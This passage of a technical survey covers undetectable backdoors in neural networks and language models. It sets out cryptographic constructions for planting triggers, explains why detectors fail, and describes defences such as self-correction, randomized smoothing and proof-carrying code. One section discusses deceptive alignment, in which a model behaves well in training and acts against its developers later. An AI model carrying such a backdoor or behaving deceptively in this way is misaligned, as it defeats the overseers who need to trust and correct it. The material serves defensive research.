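In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method. They assume that honest companies obfuscate their models before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. The company converts the trained network into a Boolean circuit, applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and converts the result back into a network. If iO and one-way functions exist, a dishonest company can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

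The live-or-dead branch suggests why undetectable backdoors are possible. As in the access routine, iO can make a program with a live branch look like one without it, and a signature check inside the branch can keep outsiders from reusing the trigger.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that even the honest models in this result must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived and far too slow to use. A reviewer can therefore refuse all such models, as they would refuse obfuscated code. This rule would exclude very few models in use today, because ordinary networks, though also hard to understand, do not contain obfuscated circuits.

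### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot expose

Bogdanov and colleagues use a different kind of trigger that makes the model produce nearly the same output for two different inputs. This matters for embedding models, which turn an image or a document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other software compares embeddings to decide, for example, whether two photographs show the same person. Someone with the key could alter an input substantially while barely changing its embedding.

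The construction applies to deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, compressing n numbers into a smaller number m. Training never changes this layer.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only by limited factors. This rules out ordinary ReLU units but allows "leaky" ones, which shrink negative numbers instead of erasing them.
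- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The trainer picks a secret vector z made of 1s and −1s, then draws the matrix at random subject to the condition that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. For example, take this matrix, which compresses three numbers into two, and let z = (1, 1, −1):

```
 0.9   -0.4    0.5
-0.3    1.1    0.8
```

Both rows give zero when multiplied by z. The inputs (10, 20, 30) and (11, 21, 29) therefore both produce (16, 43), and every later layer computes the same values for both. Adding 20 times z would not change the output either.

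Untampered matrices also have such vectors. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs in z, and when n is much larger than m, some choice almost certainly brings the signed sum of every row extremely close to zero by chance. The honest trainer doesn't know which one. Even a reviewer with unlimited time to try every z would find suitable vectors for both untampered and tampered matrices.

The tampering leaves a slight statistical trace because it favors matrices with more of these vectors. The number of such vectors varies little from one matrix to another, so the distributions of tampered and untampered matrices are almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the total variation distance between them is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, however long it runs.

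One quick test, adding up the squares of the matrix entries, comes close to that limit. Tampering forces each row to cancel against z, which removes a little of the row's randomness and makes the sum slightly smaller than usual. Suppose the first layer compresses a million pixel values into 1,000 numbers. The sum then averages a billion for untampered matrices and about 1,000 less for tampered ones, while chance variation is about 45,000. A reviewer who used this test on one model would be right about 50.4 percent of the time. If a producer tampered with every model using fresh random numbers, the reviewer would need to test roughly 20,000 models to be reasonably sure.

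More computing power would help the reviewer in another way, because anyone able to search every z could find collisions as good as the owner's. The owner's advantage exists only over people with limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues measure it by what they call the strength of the backdoor: the smallest gap between the outputs of two different inputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the owner gets when using z. A strength above 1 means that the key is worth having. They proved that the strength is at least about

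2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. The proof assumes that standard lattice problems are hard. In the million-pixel example, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Even if ten later layers each distorted distances by a factor of 100, the strength would still be around 10²⁷⁶.

By contrast, the strength of the 2022 random-features backdoor is below 1. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that it needs much smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring errors do, but Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the same model. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands, but the backdoor gives its owner nothing that a capable attacker couldn't get without the key. A reviewer of such a model should worry more about how easy it is to fool than about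 who trained it.

In preliminary experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on small pictures of clothing. Its first layer compressed 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the embeddings was about 89 percent accurate, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so a network that meets the constraints can be useful. The backdoor also worked, but at this size 2^(n/m) is only about 8 and √(nm) is 448, so the formula does not guarantee a strength above 1. If the planted vector cancels almost exactly, the sum-of-squares test would be right about 58 percent of the time.

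In another experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted much closer collisions in single-layer networks with 100 inputs. With 10 outputs, the owner's gap was 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other algorithms reached 0.03. An honestly generated matrix of that size almost certainly has no collision as close as the planted one, so a reviewer with unlimited time could detect the tampering. They think efficient reviewers could not detect it, but have not proved this.

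A company could use the same construction honestly, to prove that it trained a model. It would keep z and reveal it if someone else claimed the model as their own. Anyone could then check the company's claim by running the model on two inputs.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished image classifier

The random-features and compression constructions require layers whose weights would be random even without a backdoor. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, instead start from an already trained classifier. They alter some weights in its last, fully connected layers by adding a small signal along a secret direction and covering it with random noise. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. It pushes the network's internal representation along the secret direction, and the altered layers carry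 this signal to the attacker's chosen class.

They tested three architectures on three standard image datasets: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). ViT is a vision transformer, and the other two are convolutional networks. The last column shows how often the trigger still worked after a defender trained the altered layers for 20 rounds on a small set of clean images.

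| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger works | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
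| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Choudhary and colleagues prove that distinguishing the tampered model from the original model with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They treat the noise-only model as clean because it agreed with the original on at least 97 percent of images in every test.

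This gives the producer only limited protection. Honest trainers don't normally add noise to selected weights of a finished model. A reviewer who has the original model, for instance because the producer started from a published one, can subtract one set of weights from the other and see that someone altered them. The reviewer could not tell whether the change included a backdoor, but could reject the model anyway.

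The guarantee is also asymptotic, and the experiments show its limits at practical sizes. On images of house numbers, ResNet-18 was 94.3 percent accurate with the noise alone and averaged 85.2 percent with the backdoor. A reviewer who knew what accuracy to expect could catch most of these models by measuring it. This would not work for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which lost only 0.2 points. A producer could also recover accuracy by briefly retraining a tampered model before releasing it. One round of retraining restored the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy to 79.1 percent, and its trigger still worked more than 99 percent of the time.

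Three published detectors did little better than guessing. Their advantage (the difference between how often they flagged tampered and noise-only models) averaged 0.12. One detector reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings. Another flagged either every model or none in most settings, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard this backdoor is to detect. Each setting had only ten pairs of models, so a single model could change the advantage by 0.1.

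### Which networks in use are covered

The signature construction applies most widely, because it works on any classifier that people can run but not inspect. Most users of commercial AI models have only this kind of access. A language model picks each next token from a fixed list, much as a classifier picks a label, and a random-looking string in a prompt could carry the signature. Users who can only send prompts therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by testing.

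The white-box results cover far fewer of the networks in ordinary use. Random Fourier Features is an established method, but modern deep networks do not rely on it. The constraints of Bogdanov and colleagues exclude most classifiers, because compressing an internal representation into ten class scores violates the condition on distances. They also exclude standard language models, whose first layer is a trained table of token embeddings rather than a fixed random matrix. The image classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues tested are the closest to networks in real use, though they are small by current standards.

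Kalavasis and colleagues also consider language models. Text has no low-order digits to hide a signal in, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. Their result still requires honest companies to obfuscate their models. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether their method works for language. Their proof of undetectability depends only on how the weights change, but the attack also needs a trigger that reliably activates the secret direction. They have shown such triggers only for images.

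None of these works proves that a white-box undetectable backdoor can exist in a language model that a company trains and releases in the usual way. Still, no known method reliably finds every backdoor in such a model. Better methods might, but for the models the theorems cover, an efficient and reliable detector would break a widely trusted hardness assumption.

### Randomness the trainer did not choose

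The two random-weight constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues tamper only with numbers that the trainer should have drawn at random. A reviewer can stop all three attacks by controlling those numbers. Having the trainer reveal the numbers afterward is not enough, because the tampered ones look random too.

The check is easy when training never changes the random layer. The reviewer can require the trainer to generate the layer from a short public seed with a standard generator, then regenerate it and compare, without repeating any training. This is the same rule as requiring long constants in code to come from a public recipe. A dishonest trainer who fixed z in advance would have to try about 2ⁿ seeds, ignoring smaller factors, to find one whose matrix fits z. Starting from the matrix and looking for z is no better, because the construction assumes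 that problem is hard.

Most networks start from random weights that training then changes, so the reviewer cannot read the starting values off the finished model. They need evidence about the whole training run. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest combining a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm with one of three sources of randomness:

- The reviewer supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that they sampled the numbers correctly.
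- Several servers generate the numbers jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

Such a proof would also rule out the signature check and Choudhary and colleagues' alterations, because neither is part of an agreed training algorithm. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

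This remedy fits a customer who chooses the data and the algorithm and only rents computing power. In practice, the company that trains a model usually makes those choices too. It could then plant hidden behavior through the training data and still prove that it ran the algorithm correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces in the weights, but they have not proved this. They leave to future work the case of a supplier who provides expertise as well as computing power.

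## Neutralizing a planted trigger without finding it

A customer who receives a finished model usually had no control over its training and may be unable to tell whether it has a backdoor, but they can still choose how to use it. For some functions, they can work out the answer for one input from the answers for others, so they never have to run the model on the input that triggers the backdoor.

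### Computing an answer from other inputs

Suppose a program P should compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101, but the producer has made it return 5 instead of 78 on the input 40. The function is linear, so f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. To find f(40), the user picks a random r, say 33, runs P on 73 and 33, and gets 6 and 29. Subtracting gives −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The user gets the right answer without knowing that P is wrong at 40. The method fails only if r is 0 or 40, because P then runs on 40.

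*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) developed this idea, called self-correction. It works because x + r is as random as r. If P is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, each of the two calls gives a wrong answer with probability δ, so the result is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This holds for every x, whichever inputs the producer corrupted. If δ is 5 percent, one subtraction is wrong at most 10 percent of the time. Repeating it 15 times with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 1 in 30,000.

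To defeat the corrector, the producer would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs, and random testing is good at catching that. Rubinfeld and colleagues therefore paired each corrector with a tester that estimates the error rate. For linear functions, the tester can check whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) at random points, without a trusted copy of f. This shows only that P is close to some linear function, so the user must also check that it is the right one. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the user can choose how small a chance of failure to allow in both the tester and the corrector.

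The random inputs have to cover the whole range. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, describe a faulty calculator whose user replaces x + y with (x + r) + (y − r) for a random r. This works if the errors are scattered. But all these pairs have the same sum, so a producer who wanted to falsify one sum could corrupt every pair that adds up to it, which is only one pair in n if the calculator works modulo n. The user can avoid this by shifting the two numbers independently, running the calculator P on (x + r, y + s) and on (r, s), and subtracting the second result from the first.

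Self-correction also works for polynomials. For a quadratic function,

f(x) = 3f(x + b) − 3f(x + 2b) + f(x + 3b).

With f(x) = x² modulo 101, x = 10 and b = 7, the three values on the right are 87, 71 and 52, which give 261 − 213 + 52 = 100, the correct value of f(10). A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 calls, however many variables it has. If P errs on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, or about 11 percent for a quadratic, all the calls are right at least two thirds of the time, and a majority vote over repeated runs makes a wrong answer unlikely.

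Self-correction cannot protect the access routine, because knowing whether one string is on the staff list does not help determine whether another is.

### Checking each answer

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program's individual answers instead of judging the whole program. A result checker receives an input x and can run the program, P. It should accept if P is right on every input and reject with high probability if P's answer on x is wrong. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject.

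Suppose, for example, that P multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B and returns C. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes about three million steps. If C is wrong, the test exposes it at least half the time, so 20 independent tests miss a wrong answer with probability below one in a million. The checker does not look for a trigger, but if any trigger the producer planted makes P return a wrong product, the checker will almost certainly reject that product. Unlike a self-corrector, it then leaves the user without an answer.

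Blum and Kannan required a checker to be simpler than any known program for the task, since otherwise it might contain the same mistakes. The natural checker for the access routine is no simpler than a version of the routine without the trigger. Using it amounts to having a second, independently written routine approve every login. Many tasks given to neural networks have no known checker, because nobody can state precisely what a right answer is.

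### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues studied what a reviewer can do without a specification, using only the suspicious function and one input. Their game has four steps:

1. The producer, who knows the reviewer's method, chooses a class of inputs with their probabilities and an original function f. The function must come from a fixed family, such as all circuits up to a certain size, and outputs 0 or 1.
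2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from those inputs.
3. The producer chooses a tampered function f* from the same family. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the reviewer receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The reviewer sees the complete function, can run it on further random inputs, and must say which case it is.

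The family is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every producer.

The order of the steps matters because a producer who knows the trigger before choosing f can make adding a backdoor look exactly like removing one, as the example of Alice's credential showed. Suppose f comes from the family of point functions, each of which accepts a single string, and all 128-bit strings are equally likely. If the producer must choose f first, the random trigger will almost never be the string that f accepts. The tampered function then has to accept the trigger, so the reviewer can win by flagging any input on which the function returns 1.

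### When unlimited computing is enough

For a reviewer with unlimited time, the outcome depends on the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways. For example, the family of rules of the form "approve every loan below some amount" has VC dimension 1. Its rules can approve or reject any single loan, but none can approve the larger of two loans and reject the smaller. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of parameters.

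Christiano and colleagues proved that some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no method can guarantee more than the larger of 1 − ½(d − 1)ε and one half, which guessing achieves. If the VC dimension d is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the reviewer can win at least 98.5 percent of the time. If they differ on one input in a thousand, no method is guaranteed to do noticeably better than a coin flip. If d is a billion, ε must be far below one in a billion for the reviewer to win reliably.

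In the winning method, the reviewer labels a batch of random inputs with the suspicious function and learns a new function from them. When ε is one in a million, each batch has 200,000 inputs. At least 80 percent of such batches contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function usually predicts what f would have output. The reviewer repeats this with fresh batches, perhaps 2,000 times, then runs all the new functions on the given input and flags it if their majority output differs from the suspicious function's output.

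This fails when ε is too large because the reviewer must use small batches to avoid the tampered inputs, and small batches do not contain enough information to learn f. In the worst case, the producer picks d inputs that the family can label in every possible way, labels them by coin flips, and reverses the label of the trigger. The reviewer then cannot learn anything about the trigger's correct label from the other labels.

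Retraining thousands of times takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues also analyzed a method that draws one random function from the neighborhood of the suspicious one and compares the two on the given input. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor, and they think approximations of it that need little computation may be more practical.

### When the reviewer has limited time

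The general learning method in that proof takes exponential time, but some families can be learned faster. A family is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm can use random labeled examples to find, with high probability, a function that is right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such family is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough, because the reviewer can use the fast learner in the same voting method.

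In related work on poisoned training data, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considered producers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model a rule for recognizing triggers, anyone with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails.

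Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the text, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem related to LWE, both did no better than chance. But the reviewer needs labeled examples of the trigger and may not have any until after an attack. The result also does not cover producers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

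Learning is not always necessary. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues' reviewer only needs to run the tree once on an input, count the different bits it tests, and flag the input if the count is too high.

Suppose f and f* test k and k* bits on the trigger. At least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs follow the same two paths, and the trees disagree on all of them, so this fraction can be at most ε. One of the paths must therefore be long. It is probably the one in f*, because the trigger is random and f, having few leaves, sends most inputs down short paths. For example, a tree that reacts to one particular 128-bit string has to test all 128 bits. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and an ε below 10⁻¹⁰, a reviewer who flags every input that needs 17 or more tests wins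 at least 99 percent of the time.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function reached its answer. A similar defense for formulas would look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this approach. The tampered formula differs from a simple AND of two bits on just one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula before inspecting it might help, but whether formulas are efficiently defendable in general is an open question.

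### Why general circuits cannot be defended efficiently

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient reviewer can win the game for polynomial-size circuits with probability noticeably above one half. The producer uses a puncturable pseudorandom function F with a secret key K and a one-bit output. "Puncturable" means that the producer can make a modified key K* that gives the same outputs as K everywhere except at x*, and reveals nothing useful about K's output there.

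```
original(x):
    return F(K, x)

tampered(x):
    if x = x*:   return the wrong bit
    otherwise:   return F(K*, x)
```

The producer pads both programs to the same size and obfuscates them with iO. The tampered program stores the wrong bit, meaning the opposite of F(K, x*), as a constant. Three changes lead from the honest case to the tampered one, and an efficient reviewer cannot notice any of them:

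1. Give the reviewer the original program with x* instead of another random input. Both inputs are random, so nothing has changed.
2. Replace the program with one that uses K* and stores the right bit for x*. It computes the same function, so iO hides the replacement.
3. Change the stored bit to the wrong one. Someone who has only K* cannot tell which bit is right.

The reviewer loses even when they have the trigger. They could check the access routine's answer against the staff list, but here they have no such reference. A reviewer who had K could compute the right bit immediately.

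The reviewer's only obstacle in this same game is the amount of computation, and with unlimited time the reviewer would almost always win. If the circuits can be described in at most a million bits, their VC dimension is at most a million. Because the programs differ on one input in 2¹²⁸, the voting method then fails with probability below 10⁻³¹.

### Removing backdoors from a model

In the game, the producer chooses the data but not the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues reverse this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Nature determines the data, and the producer chooses the input to attack and can supply any model that is accurate on average. The reviewer can run the model but does not need its weights. The reviewer aims to give an answer that is essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. This answer may be wrong on a particular input, as can happen with a model without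 a backdoor, but the producer cannot influence it.

An older defense, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Christiano and colleagues note that the 2022 work on undetectable backdoors already used this approach to neutralize a backdoor, assuming the model is smooth. Smoothing does not stop a producer who targets one customer by corrupting the model on every input close to that customer's. The model's measured accuracy hardly changes because this affects so few inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues instead query points across the whole range of inputs, as in self-correction.

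Suppose the true value of a house is close to a weighted sum of n features. Subtracting f(r) from f(x + r) no longer works, because x + r may lie outside the range of real houses, where the model isn't guaranteed to be accurate. The reviewer instead picks two random points on a line through x, fits a straight line to the model's answers there, and uses its value at x as an estimate. They repeat this and take the median of the estimates.

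The difficulty is choosing the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Choosing evenly along the line doesn't achieve this. If the range is a ball centered at x, half the points would fall within half the radius, a region that in 20 dimensions holds only about a millionth of the volume. A producer could corrupt that whole region without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to choose points farther out with the right probabilities.

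The number of queries does not depend on n, the number of features, and the reviewer needs no new data, whereas learning the weights from scratch takes at least about n examples. But errors grow by a factor of about 20n. With 1,000 features, guaranteeing an answer within $1,000 requires a model that is within five cents of the truth on most houses. The producer can still shift the answer within the $1,000 margin. A second version uses some real data to estimate and subtract the producer's bias, so that the average answer is right, but it assumes that the noise in that data is not malicious. Both versions assume that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, which is rarely true of real data.

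Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to produce an entire clean model for some yes-or-no tasks. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of 1s in some set of positions is odd or even. If the true function uses only parities with large weights, every sufficiently accurate model must also give those parities large weights. A standard algorithm finds them by querying the model. The reviewer then discards the model and estimates the weights from real data. The producer has no influence on the result, because every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities.

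This works in polynomial time for decision trees of depth at most log₂ n, while the best known method for learning such trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps. However, for 1,000 input bits, the guarantee covers only models that err on at most about three inputs in 100 million.

Some such assumption about the data is unavoidable. If the true labels have no pattern, a query to the model reveals only one label, which is no more useful than one new example from the real data. Removing a backdoor then takes about as much work as training a new model. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would permit self-correction. Without such structure, these methods do not apply to language models.

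### Answering again instead of raising an alarm

A defender who cannot recognize a malicious input might still answer it correctly. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) asked when answering correctly is easier than detecting the input. In their setting, a detector must flag inputs on which the model errs, while a mitigator may either flag them or replace the model's answers with better ones.

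For classification, where each input has one right answer, detection and mitigation are equally achievable. Anyone with a mitigator can build a detector by comparing the mitigator's answers with the model's and raising an alarm if they often differ. This fails for tasks such as writing text, because two good answers to the same request usually differ.

Gluch and Goldwasser used advanced cryptography to construct a task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The questions vary in difficulty, and a valid answer to one is also a harder question. An attacker can therefore feed the model's answers back to it until one is too hard for the model. If the model learned from a million examples, the mitigator needs on the order of a thousand new ones to answer such questions. No efficient detector can recognize these questions, even with far more examples than the model had.

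The task is artificial, and the paper assumes an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether detection and mitigation remain equivalent for classification when the trainer may have planted a backdoor. Still, their result is a reason to keep trying to protect text-generating systems even if nobody can reliably detect attacks on them.

### Models that behave well until they have an opportunity

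Christiano and colleagues studied this game partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers' wishes later. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods improve average behavior but give no good guarantees about the worst case. In the analogy, f is a model that is cooperative throughout, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input containing signs that training is over.

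The theorem about unlimited computing seems encouraging here, because a reviewer can win when ε is small compared with one over the VC dimension. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that if the two models often disagreed on training inputs, training would remove the deceptive behavior. It is therefore reasonable to assume that ε is that small.

The winning method relies on the trigger being random, but a deceptive model would act on whatever its own reasoning identified as a real opportunity. The behavior would also arise from ordinary training rather than being inserted into a cooperative original, so a reviewer who trained new models to vote on each input might give them the same tendency. Methods that favor simpler or more typical functions have a similar problem, because deception might follow from a general way of pursuing goals that these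 methods also favor.

The impossibility result for circuits does not transfer directly either. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function hidden by iO, but it does produce networks that people struggle to understand, which may have a similar effect. However, developers can observe the whole training process, which might help them as much as the key K would help a reviewer in the game.

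Christiano and colleagues think mechanistic defenses are more promising than retraining. A reviewer might be able to recognize the part of a network that detects whether it is in training, much as the decision-tree method detects an unusually long path. They have few examples of such defenses, and none for large neural networks. The Alignment Research Center also suggests changing the game to resemble deceptive alignment more closely, for instance by letting the reviewer see the producer's computations or letting the producer choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

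## Requiring a proof from whoever wrote the code

A reviewer can also ask the producer to prove that the program meets its specification, then check the proof instead of judging the program. Checking is mechanical because each step must follow from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. The time it takes depends on the length of the proof, not on how many inputs the program accepts.

The earlier barriers apply to a reviewer who works from the code alone. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly judges every program, but a proof checker only has to check the proof supplied with a program, and it rejects harmless programs that lack one. Some clean circuits probably have no short proof that they are clean, but an honest producer can usually avoid writing such a circuit, because their reason for thinking the program would work is often the outline of a proof. Indistinguishability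 obfuscation (iO) can make a tampered routine indistinguishable from a clean one, but only the producer of the clean one can supply a valid proof with it.

Repeated attempts don't help a dishonest producer either, because a false statement has no valid proof. The reviewer can therefore explain every rejection in full.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula worked out this arrangement in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code. An operating system sometimes has to run small programs from strangers inside its kernel, for instance to sort network packets, and a faulty one can crash the whole machine. Necula's scheme has four steps:

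1. The reviewer publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do, such as which memory addresses it may read and write.
2. The producer sends the program and a proof. For each loop, the producer also supplies an invariant, which is a statement that holds every time the loop starts another round.
3. The reviewer's software goes through the program and writes out a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy on every input.
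4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly this formula.

The reviewer derives the formula from the delivered program, so the producer cannot attach a proof about a different one. Loop invariants let the reviewer's software consider one typical round of a loop instead of following every round, which might never finish. If someone alters the program on its way to the reviewer, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program still obeys the policy.

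In a 1996 experiment, Necula and Peter Lee wrote packet filters by hand in machine code and attached proofs that the filters were safe. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filter ran with no further checks. The eBPF verifier in Linux now does a similar job, but it has to find the proof itself.

*May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* discusses a version for language models called proof-carrying code completions. The company that runs the model has plenty of computing power, so it supplies a proof of some safety property with each piece of code, and the user's much weaker machine checks the proof.

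### Why a trigger defeats the proof

The verification condition for the access routine with the planted line has one part for each way the routine can end. Let k be the secret string.

| Where the routine ends | What must hold for every x |
|---|---|
| First YES | If x is on the staff list, then x is on the staff list. |
| Planted YES | If x is not on the list and x = k, then x is on the list. |
| Final NO | If x is not on the list and x ≠ k, then x is not on the list. |

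The middle statement is false when x is k. A sound logic has no proofs of false statements, so the producer has no proof to send.

Hiding the string behind a one-way function changes the middle statement to "if x is not on the list and f(x) = h, then x is on the list". This is false whenever a trigger exists. The reviewer may be unable to find the x that makes it false, but doesn't need to. If the producer obfuscates the whole routine with iO, the formula may grow to terabytes, too long for anyone to read. It is still false, because obfuscation preserves what the routine computes, and the specification concerns only that.

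Requiring a proof burdens some honest producers. A producer whose routine contains a dead branch of the live-or-dead kind has to delete it, which takes little work. An honest company that obfuscates its product has a harder task, because it must prove something about a program designed to be incomprehensible.

### What a specification leaves out

The access routine's specification fixes the answer for every string, which sounds complete. This version meets it too:

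```
admit(x):
    n = number of leading digits x shares with the closest staff credential
    wait n milliseconds
    if n = 32:   return YES
    return NO
```

A 128-bit string has 32 hexadecimal digits, so n is 32 exactly when x is on the staff list. The routine therefore always answers correctly, and a proof of this takes a few lines. But anyone with a precise clock can steal a credential. They try all 16 possible first digits, keep the one that takes the routine longest, then do the same for the second digit, and so on. After at most 16 × 32 = 512 attempts, they have a string that the routine admits.

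A real producer would avoid writing "wait" and could instead use an ordinary comparison that stops at the first wrong digit. This leaks the same information through timing differences of nanoseconds, and honest programmers have often written such comparisons by mistake.

The reviewer could also require the running time to be the same for every x. But a specification can only mention what the machine model represents, so nobody can state this requirement in a model without a clock. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty is shifting to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Specifications that list everything a program may do tend to leave fewer gaps than those that list what it must not do,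 because the first kind forbids effects that nobody thought of.

Even an impressive theorem about a program can leave much of the program's behavior unrestricted. A write-up on kirancodes.me quotes one of the main theorems about lean-zip, a verified compression library, which is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for a library that returned its input unchanged both times. It also doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with files that the library's own compressor would never produce, and an attacker could send such a file.

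Who writes the specification also matters. *lf-lean*, from a company called Theorem, describes a tool that automatically derives a specification from existing source code, then uses it to grade AI translations of that code into another language. This is a good way to check thousands of translations. But if the original contains a planted line, the derived specification requires the translation to keep it. A reviewer who distrusts the code's producer therefore needs a specification from somewhere else.

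A proof can cover the ordinary software around a neural network, such as the code that limits which files it may open, but no one knows how to state formally that the network gives honest advice.

### What the reviewer still has to trust

The proof checker has to be correct. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq leave this job to a comparatively small program called the kernel, so the reviewer does not have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. However, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a way around this safeguard in Lean. Lean can compute an expression's value with its ordinary evaluator or, for speed, by compiling and running it. The ordinary evaluator treated one tiny piece of text as empty, while the compiled code treated it as non-empty. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

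Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. A reviewer can also have Lean list the assumptions behind a theorem and refuse proofs that rely on compiled evaluation. Still, a dishonest producer who is good at finding bugs would look for them in the checker, since one flaw there is enough to get any program accepted. Running a second, independently written checker on the same proof makes such a flaw much harder to exploit.

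Anyone relying on a proof about source code must also trust the compiler. Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could insert a backdoor into a login program whose source was clean. Proofs about the finished machine code avoid this problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program from start to finish. The proof would hold for the compiled file even if the compiler were faulty or malicious.

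Verified code usually runs on top of unverified code. The write-up about lean-zip describes how a Claude agent tried to break the library by running it more than 105 million times on generated inputs over a weekend. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It found two bugs in all, both outside what the proofs cover, according to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

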